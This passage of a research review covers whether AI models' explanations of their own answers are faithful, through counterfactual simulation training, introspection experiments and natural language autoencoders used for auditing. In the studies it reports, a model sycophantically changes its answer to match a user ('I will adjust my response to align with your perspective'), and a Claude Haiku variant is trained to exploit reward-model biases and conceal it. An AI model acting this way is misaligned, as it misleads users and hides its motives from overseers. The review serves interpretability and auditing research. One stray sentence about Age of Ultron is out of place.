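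In a direct comparison on MMLU, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 27 points, while the method from Turpin and colleagues raised it by 5. CST had better recall and fewer false positives. One likely reason is that CST checks a listener's prediction against the target's actual answer, whereas the other method has a judge read the chain and decide whether the influence is acknowledged in it.

Most of CST's efficiency comes from the rewriting. Hase and Potts compared it with pure reinforcement learning, in which the target model writes eight chains per question and learns only from its own successes and failures. G-mean reached 78% after two hours with rewriting and after more than ten hours with reinforcement learning. On held-out cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the chains from an average of 137 words to 187. With rewriting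 they stayed at about 133 words, so chains can be honest without getting longer.

This comparison was done under the best conditions for reinforcement learning, which did very poorly with most other listeners. It has difficulty because a model that almost never admits to following a cue will produce few admissions for the reward to reinforce, even over many attempts, while the rewriter supplies them from the start.

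The training fails most clearly on dissuading cues, which argue against an option, for example with a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, compared with 22% for persuading cues. After training on four dissuading cues, the model performed perfectly on the training questions but hardly improved on new ones. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly.

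### General counterfactuals

When the second question could change in any way, training helped much less. The listener's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and only some of that came from better explanations. The uplift from the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the ethical questions about justice.

On everyday ethics and law, accuracy rose for a different reason. The listener who never saw a chain of thought also improved, so the target's answers themselves must have become easier to predict. Suppose a model says that reading a partner's diary is wrong but reading their letters is fine, and after training it says both are wrong. A listener who sees only the first answer and guesses that the model will treat the two alike would be wrong before training and right afterward. If accuracy rises from 72% to 75% without explanations and from 74% to 77%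 with them, the uplift from explanations is 2 points both before and after training. *Age of Ultron* was another example of this. Greater consistency makes a model easier to work with, but it doesn't make the model's explanations more informative.

On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly with and without the chains. Like Limpijankit and colleagues, Hase and Potts suggest that such tests work better for skills than for knowledge of specific facts. They also had trouble finding related MMLU questions on which the target and the listener disagreed, which means the listener was already predicting well and had less room to improve.

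Another experiment may explain why general counterfactuals are so hard. It moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the target had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it couldn't see. The trained model guessed which cue was coming. For example, it might discuss a comment marking the correct answer when the counterfactual question contained a professor's opinion, so its explanation didn't help the listener. A model can't mention the right factor if it can't know which factor will change, and people don't announce their follow-up questions in advance.

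Training can still improve an explanation in a way a reader would notice. In one SNLI pair, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the target answers that this doesn't imply he is hiking. Before training, its reason was that he might be on a street. The counterfactual put him on a mountain trail, and the listener predicted that the target would change its answer, but it didn't. After training, the target's reason was that he could just be standing there, which applies equally well on a trail, and the listener predicted correctly.

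A second example is more doubtful. A parent says they have stopped taking their son camping because he knows how to swim, and the target rejects this as a justification. In the counterfactual, the reason is that he can't swim. After training, the chain on the first question added that lacking the skill wouldn't stop anyone from attending a camp. This wasn't cheating, since the target hadn't seen the second question, and the remark does reflect how it judges such excuses. But the remark practically states the answer to the second question, so the listener could predict that answer while learning little else about how the target judges excuses. The rewriter's instructions encourage such remarks by allowing it to mention facts that bear on the counterfactual.

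### The donut

The main example in Hase and Potts' paper comes from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A woman writes that her husband brought home donuts and said he would eat the last one in the morning. She ate it before he got up and teased him about it until he snapped at her and slammed the door on his way out. The target model, gpt-oss-120b, has to judge whether this was morally unacceptable. It answers yes without a cue, but switches to no when the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no.

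According to the chain of thought before training, eating the donut without permission is minor and perhaps rude, but probably not morally unacceptable. The printed chain notes that the user thinks the answer is no, although Hase and Potts say it doesn't mention the user's opinion. The chain gives only moral reasons for agreeing, so a reader would expect the model to say no whatever the user thought.

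After training, the chain of thought now begins with reasons for the opposite answer. Eating the donut was inconsiderate because the husband had said he was saving it, so the answer would be yes. The chain then refers to the user's opinion and includes the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The final answer is still no, but the listener can now predict that it would be yes without the user's opinion.

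The model is as sycophantic as before. A developer would have to fix the sycophancy separately, but could now find cases of it by searching for admissions like this one.

### Reporting a cause or repeating a formula

The new chain follows the rewriter's script almost line by line, as do the others in the paper. When asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun had twice the mass, the trained model calculates that the pull would double, but then chooses "four times as much" because a comment in the prompt marks that option as correct. In a question about arson, it argues for one option and then defers to a professor who prefers the other. Since the rewriter supplied this pattern, the model could have learned to produce it without detecting anything about its own behaviour.

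The results for cues that made no difference are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. If the model recited its admission whenever it saw a cue, the listener would keep predicting changes that didn't happen, but false positives stayed below 3% on SNLI.

The model must be distinguishing, at least roughly, between agreeing with a cue and being influenced by it. A fifth of the cues pointed to the correct answer, which the model would usually have given anyway. If it had simply admitted influence whenever its final answer agreed with the cue, it would have wrongly done so in most of those cases, producing far more than 3% false positives.

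Qwen3-235B did nearly as well on held-out cues involving a ouija board and a desperate employee as it did on the cues from training, so it didn't just memorise six prompts. But all of these cues have the same structure, in which someone or something suggests an answer and the model can go along with it. The model could handle all of them by learning to work out an answer, check it against the suggestion and announce any change.

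That habit didn't extend to dissuading cues. The rewriter had a script for these too, and the model learned its wording, but on new questions it still couldn't identify when such a cue had changed its answer. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and general counterfactuals, and trained separate models for the two. A general ability to report what drives its answers should have helped with both, so the model seems to have learned a real but narrow skill.

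The admission "I would answer yes" reveals the counterfactual answer, which looks like leakage. But to say it correctly, the model has to get right what it would answer without the cue. If that answer is yes and the answer with the cue is no, the cue changed the answer, and an admission of this is true. The admission doesn't describe how the cue had that effect inside the network, or which of several considerations in the user's message influenced the answer most.

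Training may also have changed how the model decides, and the scores can't rule this out. On the Mars question, the untrained model may have adopted the answer in the comment without first working out its own, since its chain of thought simply declared that option correct. The trained model writes out the physics first, then defers to the comment. If the sentence in which it defers now helps produce the answer, the explanation is accurate because the model has started doing what the explanation describes. Researchers could test this by deleting that sentence and seeing whether the answer changes back.

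This would be fine, perhaps even better, for someone using the trained model, but it would be a problem for a developer who wants to know why last month's model gave a certain answer. It is one reason training on chains of thought is controversial.

The model seems to have had some of this knowledge before training. Hase and Potts tried several ways of prompting Qwen3-235B without CST. The most effective was to tell it that a listener would read its reasoning and predict its answer to a changed question, which might add or remove a hint. This raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. Defining faithfulness and asking it not to leave out anything important helped less than describing the test.

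## Whether a model should explain itself or be explained by another

Counterfactual Simulation Training can change the model it is supposed to explain. A separate explainer avoids this problem because the target's weights stay the same, and the explainer's training need not reward it for making the target look good. But it has only the evidence people give it, usually a set of the target's inputs and outputs. A model that explains itself might draw on information that a separate explainer lacks, because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation.

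Researchers call this possible advantage privileged access, a term from discussions of human introspection. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. She has a kind of access to this thought that observers lack. If language models have similar access, leaving the explanation to an outsider wastes it.

### An explainer trained on the target's answers

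*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) presents OPeX, a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes explanations of other models. Many earlier explainers learned from reasons that people had written, but OPeX learned by reinforcement learning, using Group Relative Policy Optimization. It writes several explanations for the same case, each receives a score, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

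The training optimizes both simulatability on new inputs and recoverability, which is how well an explanation reproduces the target's predictions on examples already seen. Suppose an explainer sees ten loan applications with the target's decisions, and writes that the target approves anyone who earns over $40,000 and has never missed a payment. If this rule matches all ten decisions, its recoverability is perfect. A list of the ten decisions would have the same recoverability, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the decision for an eleventh applicant, which only simulatability measures.

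OPeX reached about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability. Such a drop is normal when inferring a rule from examples, since several rules can fit the examples but give different answers for new cases. The 0.85 does not measure how much the explanations improved predictions. OPeX's explanations beat those written by people and those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both much more general models. In user studies, people classified 15% more accurately with OPeX's explanations than with what Malladi and Srivastava call "competent baselines".

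Explaining a general rule differs from explaining one answer. "We refused her because she missed a payment in March" can be right about one applicant and give no information about people who have never missed a payment. Chen and colleagues want explanations of single answers to generalise to other inputs, but their test lets the listener decline to predict when the explanation doesn't apply. A general rule is supposed to cover every input of its kind, so it has to be right about many more of them. But a rule that is right about 85% of applicants may be wrong about the applicant who asked for an explanation.

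An outsider can find a rule by studying hundreds of the target's answers. But an outsider who has seen only one answer has to guess what mattered in it, so privileged access should help most with explaining single answers.

Malladi and Srivastava claim only that their explanations have "behavioral faithfulness", meaning that they reflect and predict the target's observable behavior. That limit is sensible for an explainer that learns only from inputs and outputs, as the network with two copying units showed.

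### Can a model predict itself?

Binder and colleagues test for privileged access by comparing two models. By their definition, a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not.

The researchers chose facts about what a model would do. In one question, the model must give the second character of what it would write to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers check the answer by running the model on the original sentence. They trained each model on 30,000 of these questions from six datasets and tested it on six other datasets.

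Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained other models on the same number of examples to predict the first model's behaviour:

| Model being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
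| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at the task in general. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

The models might still have memorised facts about themselves. To check, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorised facts about the old model, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour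 more often than the new.

The ability has narrow limits. Models could not beat the guessing baseline when the response would be long, for example when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model first computes its likely answer internally and then reads off the property in question, which they call self-simulation. This process may handle one word but not a whole story. Even when models succeed, they report what they would do and not why, and anyone with access to a model could learn what it would do by running it.

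The researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage over an outsider. This result is less prominent, but it matters more for explanations because the question is much closer than the others to what an honest explanation has to disclose.

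### Checking for easier explanations

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and have different training data and designs. A model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicted itself. In that case, Llama's advantage would come from similarity, which another model can share. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were and concluded that models do not introspect in this domain.

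*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive. It introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer, and concludes that frontier models do have privileged access to how they would respond. It also concludes that ordinary training produces this ability without anyone aiming for it. But the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks, so a model that reports well on one subject may not report well on another.

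A self-report can also be right because the answer was visible in the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found this in experiments where models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. One set of labels described how strongly a fact the model had learned competed with a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital of France. Given examples, Llama-3-70B predicted these labels correctly 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A simple classifier given only the names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing computed by the models' later layers, got 50% and 57%. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the labels used to define the activation pattern, so that it no longer had an obvious meaning. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

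They also argue that privileged access wouldn't be enough for introspection in the full sense. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own hidden states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them. They think introspection also requires a second representation that is about those states. They accept that Binder's models may have privileged access, but point out that self-simulation would explain the results without a second representation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker standard. They don't count a model's account of how it wrote something creative as introspection, but they do count a model correctly inferring its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

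For a listener, this dispute matters less than whether the report is accurate, since a correct simulated answer is as useful as a correct introspected one. The controls still matter, because an outsider can also use anything visible in the input.

### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled out guessing from common sense by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess and then asking the models about them.

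The preferences belonged to 100 imaginary agents. One of them, Macbeth, is shopping for a condo, and every pair of condos differs on the same five attributes, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher total:

score of option o = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models were trained on 50 of each agent's choices and were never given the weights.

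The researchers then had the models make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights the models applied. These closely tracked the intended weights, with a correlation of .84 for GPT-4o. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated with the estimated weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only .10 and −.01.

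A second round of training used the correct weights for half of the agents as examples of good reports. For the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the roughly .80 that is the highest Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights. Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-4o's reports went from accounting for about 29% of the variation in its weights to about 55%.

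This training also improved models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them. For example, a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean must rely on what it already associates with him. For new agents like him, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

None of this shows that the models describe themselves better than an outsider could. In the first experiment, the original models were included to rule out guesswork, and they had no examples of the new choices to study. An outsider with those examples could run the same regression as the researchers, and the self-reports are judged against that regression's result. In the last experiment, the weights were no longer random, so another model might have guessed fairly well what Valjean looks for in a cereal, but Plunkett and colleagues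 compared each model with itself before the reporting training.

These results also leave open whether the models introspect at all. Training a model to prefer low ceilings might, as a side effect, train it to say that it prefers low ceilings. The results are still useful, because a regression needs dozens of choices between options whose attributes researchers have already listed, while getting a report from the model takes one question. If reporting could generalise to decisions that nobody knows how to break into five attributes, it would cover cases that the regression can't.

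### Describing the network's internals

In November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues tested the idea on a model's internals in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Unlike Plunkett's study, theirs compared a model's explanations of itself with other models' explanations of it. They first used existing interpretability tools to find out what was happening in the target model, then trained the explainer models to give the same answers in words.

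In their main experiment, the researchers had the explainer describe what a feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to. If a feature is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". A feature is a direction in the network's activations, so it is a list of numbers, which the researchers inserted into the explainer's input where a word would normally go. To score a description, they gave it to a simulator model, which predicted how active the feature would be on each token of some text. This applies the simulation test to a part of the network instead of its output.

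The table gives the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. The explainers trained on features, but the researchers also tested them on full activations and on the difference between activations for two similar sentences:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
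| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned activations | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B without alignment | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar known feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

The target explained itself far better than Qwen explained it, especially on the two kinds of input left out of training. It also did better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model from the same family, explained the target just as well, so a similar enough model has access to whatever the target uses to explain itself.

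The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support the same conclusion. Its activations have a different size from the target's, so the researchers needed a step to convert them. In one version, they initialized this step randomly and trained it along with the explainer. In the other, they first trained it to make the target's activations resemble the larger model's own, which nearly tripled the score on full activations. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between the explainer's and the target's activations may account for privileged access.

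Self-explanation also needed much less training data, which helps where labelled descriptions are expensive. A model judged the descriptions and scored them. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Two smaller experiments asked explainers to predict the result of an intervention. In the first, researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In the second, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. An explainer got credit only if its whole answer was right:

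| Intervention | Target | Explained by Llama | Explained by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 62.7% |

When Li and colleagues replaced activations, each model was its own best explainer, but much of this advantage doesn't seem to come from reading the activations. When they withheld the activation, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. Both scores are higher than the other model's score with the activation, and they keep at least half of the original lead. A model may do well simply because it can predict which country it would name after "Paris is the capital of", the kind of self-prediction Binder's team found.

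With hints, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues find privileged access here too, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. Holding the explainer fixed instead of the target is a fair way to look for some effect of self-access, but someone who needs an explanation of Llama has to choose between explainers, and Qwen was the better one. Llama's 18.2% was also slightly below the 21.0% it got without training, so it hardly worked as an explainer. The two explainers were about equal on the simpler question of whether removing the hint would change Llama's answer.

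The hints closely resemble the cues from earlier experiments, and training clearly helped Qwen predict their effect. Before training, it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 0.4% of cases, although the researchers had picked the questions so that about half of the answers did change.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target rather than the target itself, so the "self-explainers" in this study were also not quite explaining themselves. Developers could do the same instead of retraining the target or using a different model to explain it. A copy starts with the target's activations and whatever access comes with them, and training it doesn't alter the model that people use.

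### Reports that influence behaviour

A copy's description still has no influence on what the target does. Another way to make a report faithful is to have the system use it. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) tries this with an agent that moves around a simulated 3D building. Each of the four outer rooms contains a duck with a made-up name such as "dax" or "plork". The agent is told which duck to collect, and it does better if it remembers the names, since they usually stay the same between trials.

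As it moves, the agent produces a message about where it believes the ducks are, for example that the dax is in the red room. Roy and colleagues call this message correlationally faithful if the agent goes where the message implies, and causally faithful if the agent goes somewhere else when researchers change the message.

If the message is only a readout of the agent's memory, changing it can't affect anything. The obvious remedy is to feed it back in as an input:

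m(t+1) = f( x(t+1), z(t), m(t) )

The agent's next memory, m(t+1), now depends on what it sees, x(t+1), its last message, z(t), and its current memory, m(t). This barely helped in the experiments. The memory already contained everything in the message, so the agent had no reason to learn to use the message.

Causal Self-Talk removes that redundancy during training by replacing m(t) with the agent's memory from the start of the episode. The message is then the agent's only record of where the ducks are. The most successful version did this at random on about 3% of steps while the agent kept collecting ducks for reward, so the agent got more reward by writing useful messages and acting on them. A second version trained the agent to act as it would have with its memory intact, and a third trained it to reconstruct the lost memory. When the messages were simple codes for the ducks' locations,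 all three versions made the agent much more likely to go to the room named in a changed message. When the messages were sentences, the effect was weaker overall and the third version didn't work.

In these tests, a changed message took effect only after the researchers reset the memory again, which they list as a limitation. So the agent acts on its message when it has no other information, but it may otherwise rely mainly on memory. Similarly, a model answering an easy question may not rely much on its chain of thought.

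In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) bring language models' reports and behaviour into agreement without making one cause the other. They ask a model how it handles a type of request and, separately, give it a request of that type. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it would not produce discriminatory content, but complied when asked to argue for ignoring non-Western thinkers. A reward for consistency can fix the mismatch by changing either the stated rule or the response.

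Training the rules a model states for itself raised another model's success at predicting its refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead cut the model's failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. A developer who wants a safer model may prefer to train the behaviour, but an auditor who wants to know what the model was already doing needs the rules to be trained. The auditor should then check that this training didn't also change the behaviour, since the same weights produce both the rules and the responses. This check is unnecessary when a separate model or a copy gives the explanation, because training it leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

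Pres and colleagues also taught a model to simulate flips of 100 biased coins and rewarded it for stating biases that predicted its own flips. It got better at this even for coins left out of the reward training. As with the condo preferences, an outsider could get the same information from the model's behaviour, here by counting how often each coin came up heads.

### When a model's own account is better

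A model's measured advantage in explaining itself is largest when it explains a short answer it would give or a pattern in its activations, and when the other explainer is a very different model. The advantage almost disappears when the other model is closely related. For someone with the target model's weights, the best explainer of its internals may therefore be a copy trained to explain them, especially when labelled examples are scarce.

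In two of the three direct comparisons so far, another capable model explained how cues, hints and pushback from users influence a model at least as well as that model did itself. In the third, Qwen explained its own use of hints far better than Llama did, but Llama was too weak at the task to provide much of a comparison. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations written without special training, but the other models in that comparison had not studied the target model.

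The missing experiment would compare an explainer like OPeX, trained on thousands of the target's answers, with a trained copy of the target, scoring both on the same counterfactual inputs. If the copy scored only a few points higher, most people would be better off with the outside explainer, because it needs only the target's answers, which are usually all that users of commercial models can get.

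## Translating internal activations into words

Anyone with the target model's weights can also read its activations. Li and colleagues trained explainers that did this, but the explainers learned from descriptions that other interpretability tools had already produced, and nobody has a correct description for most activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train without such descriptions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more limited form. Here the input is an activation and the limited form is a few lines of English.

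The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, train one as follows:

1. The target model reads some text. The researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the target, called the verbalizer, receives this activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets describing the activation.
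3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the snippets and outputs a rebuilt activation.
4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small distance.

The target model itself doesn't change. Training the other two lowers this quantity:

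L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from z, and E means an average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and reconstructing from the descriptions gave 0.15, FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

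The first formula doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on another model's guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that stops at a random point and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there, such as a half-finished name or the style of a historical chronicle. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This stage brings FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

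Claude Opus 4.5 never sees an activation, so its guesses are really descriptions of the passage.

### Auditing with the descriptions

Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

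Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained the model on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the single motive behind all these habits. Auditors with the paper's new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

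The gain was large relative to the starting point, but the auditors still failed most of the time. The gain also depended on the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't help them find significantly more of the odd habits.

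Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report other limits. Descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, which they call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true, so they advise reading descriptions for themes. The method also covers only one layer, and some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

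### What rebuilding an activation verifies

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contained enough information for that particular reconstructor to rebuild the activation. A text can identify an activation, as a serial number identifies a car, without correctly describing what the activation does.

Having a listener predict the model's behaviour from an explanation is a different check from reconstructing the activation. The reconstructor has trained alongside the verbalizer and can learn what it tends to write in which situations. The listener usually hasn't trained with the verbalizer and has to take its words in their ordinary sense. Suppose the verbalizer writes about Portuguese fishing villages whenever the passage concerns South American textiles. The reconstructor could learn to build a textile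 activation from these words, but a human reader would be misinformed.

Researchers have found little sign of the most obvious danger of this joint training, a private code hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a separate model reword descriptions from a released autoencoder. The rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% of the distance to one built from another activation's description. So the reconstructor mostly relies on content that survives rewording, though that content can still be false.

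Denamganaï tested this by having the reconstructor pick the description that best matched an activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, it picked correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result could be due to chance. The test also assumes that the original claim was true. Since these descriptions contain many false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would make the reconstructor look worse than it is.

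Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reports that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

Descriptions can help a listener even when most of their claims are false or unsupported. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a separate model only the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. That model picked the real continuation of the passage from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, although between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the passage or had no support in it. One passage gave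 a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames resemble the right one, which may be enough for a reconstructor to recover the activation.

The reward can also overlook true information. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible average error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that z could be describing, each of length 1. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the best error is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, and the error is still 2. The verbalizer has no incentive to include this fact. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for helping to remove random noise from an activation,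 which can give credit for such facts. On three models it kept much of the gain in usefulness, while false claims increased less during training than with the original method.

Better reconstructions also don't necessarily lead to better predictions of behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read a description of its activation at the final square and predicted whether removing that square would have changed the answer. The judge's accuracy improved over the first 100 rounds of training but not over the next 400, although the reconstructions kept improving. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that activations contain little information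 about what the model would have done otherwise. This would fit another team's finding that activation tools don't improve counterfactual predictions.

### Starting from false statements

The verbalizer learns to write from Claude's guesses, so those guesses might determine the claims in its later output. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in August 2026. They used Anthropic's published code with a fifth of the documents and changed only the guesses. Lek and colleagues also discuss this experiment.

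In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal and that the next word would be "barley", but it still quoted the last word correctly.

A second autoencoder started from ordinary guesses. Another model then broke the descriptions from both into separate claims and scored each for what Zhang and Turner call plausibility. They mean that the claim is true of the passage, not that readers find it convincing:

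| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements ended with nearly the same FVE as the ordinary autoencoder, even though 99.3% of the first one's claims were implausible and the second was about eleven times as accurate. Reinforcement learning did little to correct the false statements, and it made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less accurate.

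Zhang and Turner suggest two ways such false text could work. First, a few true details may carry most of the information. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the final token, and an autoencoder trained on only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which topic.

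The same study also found some robustness to irrelevant text in the guesses. Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every guess declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 rounds. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions had a length limit, so words that didn't help the reconstructor took space from words that could. Training therefore removes text that is useless for rebuilding the activation, but it can keep a false statement that helps.

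If a description says that a recipe is about dogs, the description is probably wrong, although, as Zhang and Turner acknowledge, a claim can be false about the passage and still be true of what the model was computing. The more important doubt is whether the result applies to larger models. Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder was right about 64% of themes, 28% of named people or things and 24% of details, far better than either Qwen autoencoder. Yet its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth.

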